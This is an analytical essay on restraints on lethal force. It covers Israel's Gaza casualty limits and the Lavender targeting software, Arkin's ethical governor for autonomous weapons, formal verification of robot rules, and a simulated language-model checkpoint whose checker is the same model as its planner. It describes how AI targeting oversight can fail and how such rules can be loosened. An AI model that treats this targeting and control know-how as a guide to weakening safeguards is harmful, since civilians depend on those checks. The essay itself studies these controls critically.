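+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, had published a similar account eight months before the Times. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported that officers were allowed to kill fifteen or twenty civilians for each junior fighter, where previously they could kill none. It also reported that the army had several times approved more than a hundred civilian deaths to kill a battalion or brigade commander. The highest figure came from a source who claimed that the army had authorized about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. Kingsley likewise found that senior generals, and sometimes politicians, had approved a few strikes that they expected to endanger more than a hundred people.

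The two investigations differ on dates. One of Abraham's sources remembered that the limit was fifteen in the first week, then fell to five and later rose again, but the orders the Times reviewed set it at twenty until November. Both accounts could be right if some units worked under a lower limit than the general order allowed.

### How good the evidence is

The figure of twenty is well supported. Abraham relied on six anonymous intelligence officers who had worked with the targeting software. Kingsley's team interviewed more than a hundred soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets. They also reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers familiar with them. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels, and fighters hiding among civilians.

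Israel's military, the IDF, disputes much of the rest. In a reply to the Guardian, it wrote that officers individually assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each target, and that it does not carry out strikes when the harm would be excessive. It added that its legal policy on who is a lawful target had not changed during the war. By the military's own account, then, the orders changed policy within a legal limit that stayed the same.

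This defence is hard to reconcile with what some officers described. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked in a target operations room, claimed that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist" for junior fighters. If officers approved strikes only because they expected fewer than twenty civilian deaths, nobody made the judgement the law requires. Twenty civilian deaths might also be excessive for killing one low-ranking man at home. The American value of zero was stricter than the law requires, but a limit of twenty for such a target may have permitted attacks that the law forbids.

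Much of the evidence published since then is less independent than it looks. In September 2026, Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In *'NAZA'*, Abraham and Szor (2026) explain that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and had already published some of the testimony in news reports. The film adds witnesses but is not a separate check on Abraham's earlier work. One interviewee describes a map on which officers could select a building and see how many people a strike might harm. He also claims that the army approved a strike estimated to kill 500 civilians.

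The military called that claim "completely false". It said that it had never approved a strike with an estimate anywhere near 500, and that nobody could verify the man's service or role (Ynet, *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths*, 2026). Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, objects that intelligence officers saw only part of the process, and that their estimates were inputs to decisions made elsewhere. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Both objections are reasonable against the claim about 500 deaths, which rests on one anonymous man's account. They have less force against the limit of twenty, because the Times saw records and spoke to people who approved strikes.

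Israel faces a genocide case at the International Court of Justice, and a UN commission has concluded that it committed genocide, which Israel denies. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) quotes a UN special rapporteur who reported in June 2025 that Israel had developed Lavender, the Gospel and a third system to generate lists of targets. These inquiries cover much more than the casualty limits. Kingsley reported in 2024 that a military panel was investigating hundreds of strikes. At that point, he reported, the army had dismissed two officers over the air campaign, but nobody had faced charges.

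### What Lavender and the Gospel did

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender marks people and the Gospel marks buildings. Engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar features, such as frequent changes of phone, and rated nearly everyone from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a fighter. People above a chosen score became potential targets. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home.

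The army could adjust the cut-off score separately from the limit on bystander deaths. One officer recalled that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". He added that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. A lower cut-off could therefore put more civilians on the target list even if the limit on bystander deaths stayed the same.

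The military denies using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist and describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Kingsley also describes Lavender as a database of suspected fighters' phone numbers and addresses, and the Gospel as one of several systems that combined phone calls, satellite images and other intelligence. But Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the army's data science and AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and chose a threshold. He did not name the tool, but his description fits Abraham's account of Lavender and is hard to reconcile with the military's denial. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems.

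The software removed a shortage of approved targets that had limited the bombing. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the 35 days to 10 November, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014 and at about three times the daily rate.

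This increase came partly from software and partly from the order of 7 October, which had made thousands of junior fighters eligible targets. Finding them by the old method would have taken far longer. Slow vetting had limited the number of strikes in earlier wars, although nobody seems to have designed it for that purpose.

### Less time to check

In earlier wars, officers had to gather evidence that a man was a senior fighter, find his home and establish when he was there. According to Abraham's sources, the check for junior fighters was much shorter. About two weeks into the war, after a sample of several hundred names suggested that Lavender was right 90% of the time, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about twenty seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

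At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Spending an hour on each name would take 180 times as long. If the 90% accuracy figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not fighters. The casualty limit did not protect them, because it applied only to the civilians around a target, and the target himself was presumed to be a fighter.

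Kingsley found that some units confirmed a man as a fighter only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denies that this was its policy and told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that people may take a system's recommendations for granted even when the decision is formally theirs alone. The officer with twenty seconds could still decline a recommendation, a power that Shany and Shereshevsky value, but he said he had "zero added value" beyond a stamp of approval.

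Estimates of bystanders also became cruder. According to Kingsley, the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to work out what share of residents had left each one. It then assumed that people had left a particular building at the same rate. If half the neighbourhood had gone, it counted five people in a house that had ten residents before the war. Officers rarely counted the dead afterwards, so they could not tell how wrong the estimates were. Senior American officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was dangerously inaccurate.

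On 16 November 2023 a strike aimed at a tunnel destroyed the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, but relatives had since moved in. Of the 52 people inside, survivors counted at least 42 dead. Most of the neighbourhood had left, so the formula would have given only a handful of occupants (about three if four fifths had gone, for example), and a limit of five would not have stopped the strike.

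### When the limit and the list grow together

An invented case shows the separate effects of the limit, the number of targets and the checking. An army has a list of 100 men, all at home. Twenty are alone, thirty are with four civilians each, and fifty are with twelve each. A strike kills everyone in the house. Officers may approve any strike within the limit without asking their superiors, and they approve every one they can. Software then extends the list to 1,000 men with households in the same proportions.

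| Limit per strike | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 civilians | 50 strikes, 120 civilian deaths | 500 strikes, 1,200 civilian deaths |
| 20 civilians | 100 strikes, 720 civilian deaths | 1,000 strikes, 7,200 civilian deaths |

Raising the limit alone multiplies civilian deaths by six, lengthening the list alone multiplies them by ten, and doing both multiplies them by sixty. The maximum number of deaths the rules would permit, which is the number of targets times the limit, rises from 500 to 20,000.

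The table assumes accurate estimates. If the army keeps the limit at five but, because of poor checking, wrongly believes that 60% of residents have fled, it counts a house with twelve civilians as having 4.8. The limit then blocks no strikes, and the longer list again produces 7,200 deaths. If one man in ten is also on the list by mistake, 100 of the 1,000 targets are themselves civilians.

Someone reviewing these strikes one at a time would not see the total. Ben Daniel criticizes the real campaign on these grounds, arguing that the law applies to each attack separately while the software produced thousands of them. He goes further and concludes that AI supplied the means for a genocide that Israel's leaders intended. The arithmetic cannot establish intent, but it shows why a limit per strike is a weak control on a whole campaign.

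A limit on the total number of civilians endangered would offer more restraint than a limit per strike. The daily limit of 500, which lasted two days, would have allowed just over one endangered civilian per target at the reported average of about 430 targets a day. But Michael Schmitt told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read such a limit as a quota to fill.

How much each change contributed in Gaza remains unclear. Airwars, a London-based monitor that Kingsley cites, recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least fifteen people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had documented anywhere. A higher limit would produce that result, but so would the heavier bombs and fewer warnings that the army had also adopted. The tighter rules of November do not fully explain the later decline in bombing either. One of Abraham's sources thought the army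 stopped striking junior fighters mainly to save munitions.

### What a number can and cannot do

A programmer can implement "no more than five" far more easily than "not excessive". The software can record the estimate, the limit in force and who approved any exception, and an investigator can later count the strikes that broke the rule, as happened after Hatra. Researchers can also use a number as a benchmark, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) does when it tests language models' targeting choices against the American casualty value.

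The log is only as useful as the estimates in it. A record showing "expected: 3, limit: 5" for the Malaka house would have looked like compliance. The army would also need to carry out checks after each strike, like those Allen ordered in Afghanistan, and use the results to correct its model. As a further safeguard, an autonomous weapon could assume the highest plausible number of occupants, in addition to following Petraeus's rule when nobody can assess the risk. This assumption would block many lawful strikes in a crowded city, so commanders would press to relax it.

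The larger weakness of a numerical limit is that it can be changed quickly. With one order, Israel's high command raised the standard limit for mid-ranking officers to twenty civilians throughout the campaign. Kingsley reports that some commanders still tried hard to maintain their standards, but a fleet of drones updated by radio would lack that check.

The same speed helps when a government wants to tighten the rules, as Israel did in November. Designers could slow loosening by requiring a second authority to approve any increase, or by making each increase expire after a few days unless someone renews it. They could also build in a ceiling that no message can raise. These measures would not have stopped a high command determined to raise the limit on 7 October if it controlled both approvals and the workshop that could change the ceiling. But an expiry rule might have forced the generals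 to justify the limit of twenty again within days, when they knew more about the threat and about whom the strikes were killing.

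## Arkin's ethical governor

The casualty limits in Gaza restrained strikes only as far as officers applied them. Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software that would let a weapon apply such limits itself. The software, called the ethical governor, checks each use of force a robot proposes against coded rules and blocks any that the rules do not allow. It was the first detailed attempt to build the law of war and rules of engagement into an autonomous weapon.

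The US Army Research Office funded the work. Arkin's final report on the project, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), described the aim as an artificial "conscience" that might make robots behave more humanely than soldiers do under great stress. In an online survey by his group, two thirds of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it found unethical. The soldiers and policymakers who responded were more inclined to want equal standards for robots and soldiers. The typical respondent was a young Western man who liked technology, so the survey is a poor guide to public opinion.

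Arkin called the first version of his design "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the conclusion of the 117-page report that introduced it. The security technologist Schneier (2008) quoted that conclusion in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

### From a proposed shot to permission to fire

The ethical governor is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. In Arkin's robot, one program proposes actions, and motors and weapons carry them out. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the governor as largely a "bolt-on component" between that program and the hardware. If the program proposes launching a missile, the command has to pass the governor before it reaches the launcher.

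The governor first turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". The sensors also supply a degree of certainty about what the target is. The robot may not fire if this certainty is below a minimum set before the mission, though it can move to get a better look.

The governor next checks the prohibitions, a set that the designers call CForbidden. Some come from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and others come from the ROE, such as a ban on firing outside the mission area. Each prohibition is a record with a description for human readers, its origin, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical condition. If the condition of any active prohibition is true, the robot holds its fire.

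If no prohibition applies, the governor permits the robot to fire only when at least one duty in a second set, CObligate, applies. These duties come from the mission's rules of engagement, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that legal permission alone is an inadequate basis for lethal force and that the mission's orders should define exactly when the robot must use it.

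Finally, a collateral damage routine searches for a weapon and a release point that would keep the expected harm acceptable. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

These steps combine into one logical condition. Let F₁ to Fₘ be the conditions in CForbidden and O₁ to Oₙ those in CObligate. Let D mean that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, and H that the routine has found an attack with acceptable harm. The robot has permission to fire only if

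D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ H

is true, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". If someone deletes every obligation, the robot can never fire. If someone deletes every prohibition, it can attack anything the obligations name, subject only to the checks on certainty and collateral damage.

Requiring an obligation before the robot can fire is a restraint beyond the law. But the design also removes the choice not to fire once an obligation applies and the other checks pass. Shany and Shereshevsky object to this kind of weapon, which fires whenever its orders permit.

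### How the routine chooses a weapon

Arkin's team built a prototype of the governor for a simulated unmanned aircraft and invented figures for each weapon. Against a small convoy, a chain gun was 2% effective, a Hellfire missile 20% and a 500-pound guided bomb 90%. The bomb could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, and the missile only up to 20 feet.

The routine starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would neutralize the target. It rejects points that breach a prohibition and keeps the one with the lowest estimated harm. It then checks that harm against the amount justified by the target's importance, which is rated from 1 to 5. A target at level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. If the harm is too great, the routine moves to a less effective weapon and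 searches again.

In one test, the aircraft found an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment block on another and a parked taxi on a third. The governor rejected a release point from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital. It selected one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

The routine accepts the first weapon whose harm is tolerable, so it stopped there and did not test whether a missile would have spared the taxi as well. Choosing the bomb may have been lawful, because the missile was much less likely to succeed and Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. An army that wanted more restraint could make the routine compare all the weapons and pick the least harmful one with a reasonable chance of success, or rate every target at level 1.

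The harm estimate also includes enemy casualties, so the routine comes slightly closer to Pictet's maxim in its treatment of fighters near the target. It cannot spare the target himself, because it considers only attacks that would neutralize him.

### The cemetery

In July 2006 an American drone in Afghanistan photographed a large group of Taliban fighters, about 190 by NBC's account, standing in rows at what was probably a funeral. US forces considered a strike but did not fire because their rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. The Associated Press reported the decision that September, and Arkin's team recreated the scene to test the governor.

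The simulated aircraft was carrying four missiles and two bombs, and the team had set its controller to propose an attack on any enemy it identified. It found the fighters inside the kill zone. The governor generated four statements: the target is within the kill zone, the robot has identified it, it is a gathering of enemy troops, and it is near a cultural landmark. One active prohibition had this condition:

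TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Both parts were true, so the governor blocked the attack and reported which rule had stopped it. It did not go on to check the obligations or run the collateral damage routine. The American officers had also decided not to attack.

The prototype recorded the origin of this prohibition as the law of war, which is doubtful. Article 53 of Protocol I protects historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of a people's cultural or spiritual heritage, and an ordinary graveyard seldom qualifies. The article also forbids hostile acts directed against such places, but the Americans would have been targeting the fighters. If civilian mourners stood among them, the proportionality rule would apply, but it weighs civilian harm against military advantage and does not ban every attack near a landmark. The officers in 2006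 seem to have shown more restraint than the law required, and the programmers coded that restraint as a legal duty.

The label matters because the design stores the two kinds of rule differently. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in long-term memory between missions, and changing them requires special permission from two people. Rules for a particular mission are in short-term memory, and commanders routinely replace them. The programmers made the cemetery rule harder to remove by filing it as law, but they also misinformed every later operator about what the law requires. An army that wants an extra restraint to last could store it in long-term memory but label it as policy.

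The scenario was an easy test because the simulator supplied the facts that a real drone would have struggled to establish, including who the men were. The test showed that the governor could apply a rule to correct information, which was a reasonable first step in 2009.

### The lone soldier

Suppose the robot in the abandoned trench has a governor with only the ordinary legal prohibitions. None of these protects the unarmed soldier, so whether he lives depends on the obligations for the mission and any prohibitions the commander has added.

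| Rules for the mission | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Engage enemy soldiers in the trench | Fires at once |
| Engage armed enemy soldiers in the trench | Holds fire, because he is unarmed |
| Engage enemy soldiers in the trench, but not until 60 seconds after a warning | Warns him, waits, then fires unless he has surrendered |
| Engage enemy soldiers in the trench, but not an unarmed one whom friendly troops can safely reach | Holds fire if it has information that troops can reach him |

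The second rule set protects him with the smallest change, since adding one word to the obligation removes the reason to fire. It also protects an unarmed man who is running to fetch a machine gun. The last set, the capture-first rule, requires information that troops could reach the target safely, which no sensor on the robot can provide by itself.

Arkin's algorithm provides for taking prisoners only when an attack would be illegal. If a target the robot has already identified surrenders or is disabled by a wound, the governor changes his status and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. It does not do this for a healthy soldier in a trench who has not surrendered.

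### Overrides and the responsibility advisor

People can overrule the governor in either direction. An operator who thinks the robot is about to fire in error can stop it immediately from the console. To make it fire when the governor forbids it, two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must send separate codes. The screen first lists and explains each rule they would break, and they have to tick off each one. Afterwards the system would notify military lawyers and international authorities, a step few governments seem likely to accept.

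Arkin and colleagues treat permission to fire as a variable that the override reverses. This is simple, but the same signal can either permit or forbid firing, depending on the governor's last decision. If an operator tries to stop the robot just as the governor withdraws permission, reversing the variable would restore it. The requirement for two codes should prevent this, though separate commands for "stop" and "fire anyway" would be safer.

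They also suggest that designers might be wise to leave out the second kind of override, so that people can only make the robot more cautious. This is one of the most useful ideas in the design for restraint beyond the law. However, the authority to relax a policy is different from the authority to break the law of war. A commander may have good reasons to lift the cemetery rule, and if he has no lawful way to do it during a mission, he might send a weapon without a governor next time.

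Before a mission, a program called the responsibility advisor confirms the operator's identity and training, shows him the available missions, and presents each obligation in plain language with related news cases. It then lists any prohibitions that have changed since his training. He has to accept them one at a time, then type his name to take responsibility.

Arkin's team designed the advisor partly to answer the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. The team replies that the problem can be solved if the people involved explicitly accept responsibility at each stage. A signature shows who sent the robot and under what rules, and an investigator could use it to find out who had loosened a restraint. But signing does not give a person any more control over a sensor that mistakes a shepherd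 for a sentry, and it seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot control.

There is little evidence that the advisor works. In the team's feasibility test, one experimenter played a first-time user on two missions. One was the cemetery, and the other re-enacted an Apache attack in Iraq in which a pilot was told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right rules for both. The team planned further experiments on whether the advice changed what users decided. Without such results, it is plausible that operators would click through the screens as fast as the officers in Gaza went through Lavender's names.

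### "Guilt" after unexpected harm

Another component, the ethical adaptor, restricts the robot's weapons after an attack does more damage than expected. Arkin explains in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that it uses a mathematical model of guilt from psychology, though the robot need not feel anything. The software raises a number when the harm from an attack exceeds the estimate, and as the number passes set levels, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons. Arkin's team demonstrated this in simulation.

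*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, from the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, objects that software like the adaptor acts only after an atrocity. That is true, so the adaptor cannot replace the governor. But most of the harm in a long campaign comes after the first mistake. In Gaza, an automatic cut-off triggered by bad estimates of the number of bystanders might have stopped some of the later strikes.

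The adaptor could do so only if someone or something counted the victims. A drone that failed to detect a family inside a house before the strike will probably not detect them under the rubble afterwards, so its guilt value will stay at zero. The adaptor would work better with reports from people on the ground, though these may take days to arrive.

### Perception, judgment and the comparison with soldiers

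The governor depends on statements from other software. Arkin and colleagues assume accurate target identification, which they acknowledge was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected faster processors, more kinds of sensors and data from many viewpoints to make machines better than people at identifying targets. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but recognizing that a person is surrendering is harder than recognizing a tank.

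Errors also add up. If permission to fire depends on six statements, each is right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, then all six will be right in 0.97⁶, or 83%, of cases. In the remaining sixth, the governor applies its rules correctly to at least one false statement. Many such errors would only make the robot hold fire, but some would let it shoot when it shouldn't. Designers can make wrongful shots rarer by demanding much more certainty that there is no hospital nearby than that there is one, but the robot will then hold fire more often when it could have permissibly shot.

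A separate problem is that the prototype reduces proportionality to a five-line table. The team called the table's values purely hypothetical, but neither better values nor a casualty threshold could replace a judgment about the particular attack. Someone also has to rate each target's importance, which can change within an hour during a battle.

The table is easier to defend if it can only block attacks. An officer would judge proportionality for a known target before launch, and the governor would stop the attack if the estimated harm rose above what the officer had approved. For a weapon that finds its own targets, the officer could set the limit at zero expected civilian deaths, as American commanders sometimes did, but the weapon would then be useless in many towns.

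Arkin accepts these difficulties because soldiers do badly too. They are frightened and angry, and they often kill civilians in what they believe is self-defence. A robot need not protect itself, so it could wait for better evidence. Arkin put this forward as a hypothesis, which a simulation without soldiers could not test.

The advantage he describes also comes from taking the soldier off the battlefield, and remote control does that too, as the captures in Ukraine showed. So an autonomous robot should often be compared with a calm remote operator, and its main advantage over that operator is that it keeps working when the link fails. A governor could also help the operator. Arkin and colleagues want the system to warn of rule violations even when a person is in direct control, and to require a second pull of the trigger before it fires.

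None of this restrains the people who own the software. They can switch a prohibition to inactive, enlarge the kill zone, lower the required certainty or write an obligation to attack every man of military age, and the condition for permission would work exactly as before. The two-person rule makes some of these changes harder, and the logs make them easier to trace. But a bolt-on component can be removed, and a defence ministry that controls both keys can always use them. The governor protects best against a single operator who acts in haste or anger, and against a commander who wants to break a rule without leaving a record.

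### Proving that software follows its rules

Even an honest owner needs to know that the code does what the rules require. In the algorithm that Arkin's team first published in 2009, the robot optimizes the attack for proportionality and then engages the target. The algorithm has no branch for cases where every option causes too much harm, so a programmer working only from it would have built a robot that fired anyway. According to the accompanying text, the governor blocks the attack in such cases, and the later version of the algorithm includes the missing branch.

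Computer scientists look for such gaps with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. The condition for permission to fire is small enough to check by hand. D, H, "some prohibition applies" and "some obligation applies" can each be true or false, which gives 16 combinations, and the robot may fire in exactly one of them. Thirty such conditions would give just over a billion combinations, which a computer can still check.

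Real robots also act over time, which can lead to mistakes that are easy to miss. Suppose the rule is that the robot must wait sixty seconds after a warning before firing. It warns one soldier, the minute passes, and a second soldier comes round the corner. If the program stores only the fact that a warning has been given, it may shoot the second soldier without warning him. A tool called a model checker explores every sequence of events that a model of the system allows, so it would report this violation, which testers might not think to try.

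Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied this method to a robot's ethical choices in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). They built a program that ranks its possible plans by an ethical policy written in advance, then used a model checker to prove that it always picks the most ethical plan available, based on the information it has. Their examples involved unmanned aircraft, not weapons. The approach requires an explicit program with stored beliefs and plans to make the robot's top-level decisions, because a model checker cannot prove the same thing about a large neural network.

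The last part of the claim, about the robot's information, sets its limits. For a weapon, a checker might prove

□(B(surrendering) → ¬fire)

where □ means "at every moment" and B means that the statement is among the robot's stored beliefs. So the robot never fires at someone whom it has recorded as surrendering. What the man in front of it needs is □(surrendering → ¬fire), with no B. The two are equivalent for his purposes only if the sensors recognize every surrender. With a detector that misses one in twenty, a robot with perfectly verified software may still shoot one surrendering soldier in twenty. Only statistical testing against real or realistic scenes can establish that rate.

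Verification also takes the coded rule as given. Suppose a programmer defines surrender as "hands raised AND weapon on the ground". A model checker could prove that the robot always obeys this definition. The robot could still shoot a surprised soldier who has raised his hands with a rifle slung on his back, though he is protected on the ICRC's reading of the law. A military lawyer reading the definition would be more likely to find this error than the model checker would.

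An army or supplier could use these proofs to support a promise of restraint beyond what the law requires. If it promised a sixty-second warning, for example, it could show an inspector that no sequence of inputs lets the verified program skip the warning. The inspector would still need to know that the weapon in the field runs the same program, and someone would have to repeat the proof after each update.

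### Mission plans that a computer can check

At the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, a group led by Don Brutzman moved the checking from the moment of firing to the orders that a robot receives before it leaves. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues argue that people can supervise robots ethically without constant communication if the orders contain suitable limits, such as no-fly zones, time limits and steps that need permission. Their 2018 paper, *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision*, applied the idea to robots at sea. It suits the conditions there well because an underwater vehicle may be far from its commander and out of contact for long periods.

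The group writes missions in a formal vocabulary, called an ontology, that defines goals, limits and the relations between them. A program can then check a plan before launch. For example, a plan for an armed patrol boat might have four steps: search an area, identify a vessel, ask for permission, and fire a warning shot. The planner has to specify what happens if a step fails or would breach a limit. If the planner accidentally lets a failed identification lead straight to the warning shot, the program can detect this and reject the plan.

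In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman and Blais (2020) want validated orders to give commanders confidence that robots will do what they are told and will not do what is forbidden. This confidence is justified for the plan's logic, because the checker can show that every route to a shot passes through a step marked "permission granted", or that no route enters a forbidden zone. It cannot show that the boat will identify a fishing vessel correctly or navigate accurately enough to stay out of the zone. The software that runs the plan must also follow it faithfully, and this has to be verified separately.

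Much of this work concerns missions where killing is unlikely. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* describes a study of four standard missions, and the scenarios Brutzman lists in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* include a search for a sailor overboard and an escort for refugees in a lifeboat. Such missions are sensible for developing the method, but they do little to test a restraint. A harder test would include a valuable target that the robot could hit only by crossing a boundary, and commanders who wanted the boundary moved.

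The two designs complement each other. A plan checker can find a bad order while the staff still have time to rewrite it, and a governor can catch an order that has since become unlawful, for example because a school bus has stopped beside the target. Both keep a readable record of the rule that applied, so a later reviewer can see whether a restraint was present and who, if anyone, removed it.

Neither Arkin's governor nor the Naval Postgraduate School group's work has gone as far as Arkin hoped. The group has demonstrated its concepts in tests and simulation and has planned field experiments. No armed force has publicly reported putting Arkin's governor into a weapon in service. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called ASIMOV to develop ways of measuring how well autonomous systems could follow military ethics, but it does not build the systems.

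Progress has been slow partly because programmers have to translate every phrase of an order into conditions that sensors can report. Developers can now give a language model its rules in ordinary English instead, but they lose the short logical condition that made it possible to check Arkin's governor.

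## Rules of engagement given to language models

Language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text. A commander could give one the same rules of engagement he gives his officers. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well these models plan operations, reports that the US Department of Defense has moved from studying generative AI to piloting it, but that how to evaluate it is still an open question.

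### Rules for the people who use AI

In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes that armies regulate military AI through their rules of engagement (ROE). International law contains no specific guidance on AI, and ROE already turn law and policy into orders for a particular mission. They can also cover matters that no treaty mentions, such as how much error a commander will accept from a system.

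Rules of engagement for an AI system might specify what tasks operators may use it for, where they may use it, and whether a person controls it directly, shares control with it or only supervises it. They might also set time limits and forbid particular targets. They could require the system to flag unexpected events, and require the operator to refer some decisions to a superior or consult a lawyer. They could also require a new legal review if the software develops new features.

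Most of these rules bind people, so an army can enforce them like any other order. An officer who uses a drone outside its permitted area has disobeyed, whatever the drone did there. But the rules can determine how the drone treats someone it finds inside the area only if they are also given to the drone in a form it can apply. Vestner sees an advantage in letting commanders adapt rules of engagement during a mission, within a letter of authority that sets out who may change what. A commander who can adapt a limit can usually drop it, so restraint beyond the law depends heavily on what that letter allows.

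### A language model at a checkpoint

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, gave written rules to a language model. Their system, which exists only in simulation, directs drones, ground vehicles and robots around a military checkpoint with four gates when an operator types an order or a sensor raises an alert.

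The rules are thirty short English sentences in a file: ten rules of engagement, ten on how to handle events, and ten on what each machine can do. When an order arrives, a retrieval program compares it with every rule and picks the three most similar. The program sends those three rules to a language model, together with the order and the machines' current positions. The model returns a list of machines and commands in a fixed format, using only predefined names and command templates.

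A checker called JudgeLLM compares the plan with the rules before any machine moves, and afterwards checks whether the machines did what the plan required. The second check can help when a drone has gone to the wrong gate, but it would come too late to stop a shot.

The retrieval step is a weak point. One of its two measures is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of different words in both together:

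J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The test order "Send all assets to the east gate immediately" shares three of sixteen words with the rule that every gate must keep at least one machine, so J is 0.19. The order scores 0.13 against a rule about machines with low batteries and 0.12 against the rule not to redeploy everything without a confirmed threat. It shares no words with the rule that operators cannot override the ROE, which is the rule an operator giving this order is most likely to test. The other measure tolerates small differences in wording and may change the ranking, but it also compares wording rather than importance. In the paper's example of an unknown vehicle, the three retrieved rules do not include the ban on lethal force without confirmed hostile intent. The designers could include all thirty sentences in every prompt, since they would easily fit.

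The checker that Solanki and colleagues call independent is the same language model that proposes the plans, given different instructions. Suppose one in ten of the model's plans breaks the rules. If an independent checker missed one violation in ten, one plan in a hundred would break the rules and still go ahead. If the checker misreads the rules in the same way as the model that proposed the plan, as many as one plan in ten could.

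### Which of the checkpoint rules go beyond the law

Several of the ten rules of engagement ask for more restraint than IHL does.

| Checkpoint rule | Compared with IHL |
|---|---|
| ROE-01: no violent force unless sensors confirm hostile intent | Stricter than status-based targeting of identified enemy fighters |
| ROE-02: identify unknown people and vehicles before escalating | Close to the duty to verify targets, but also covers milder steps such as blocking a road |
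| ROE-03: try de-escalation before containment or force | Stricter |
| ROE-05: operators cannot override safety rules or the ROE | Stricter, because it also stops operators from relaxing limits that are only policy |
| ROE-08: only observe and report if non-combatants may be present | Stricter, because proportionality allows some expected civilian harm |
| ROE-10: default to defensive monitoring if intent is unclear | Close to the presumption of protection for people who may be civilians, but stricter for enemy soldiers |

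If the unarmed soldier from the trench walked up to this checkpoint instead, ROE-01 and ROE-10 would require the system to watch him rather than shoot, and under its rules for unknown arrivals, a ground robot should warn him. These rules would protect him better than most of the rules considered so far, though protecting him is easier at a checkpoint than in an assault because the defenders can usually wait.

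The comparison also depends on the checkpoint's purpose, because human rights law may already require troops who are policing civilians rather than fighting to try milder means first. The file gives each rule a priority, such as "critical" or "high", but does not record whether the rule comes from law or policy. A commander with authority to relax policy therefore cannot tell from the file which rules he may relax. Arkin's prototype did record an origin for each prohibition, though it got the cemetery rule wrong.

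### Ten commands

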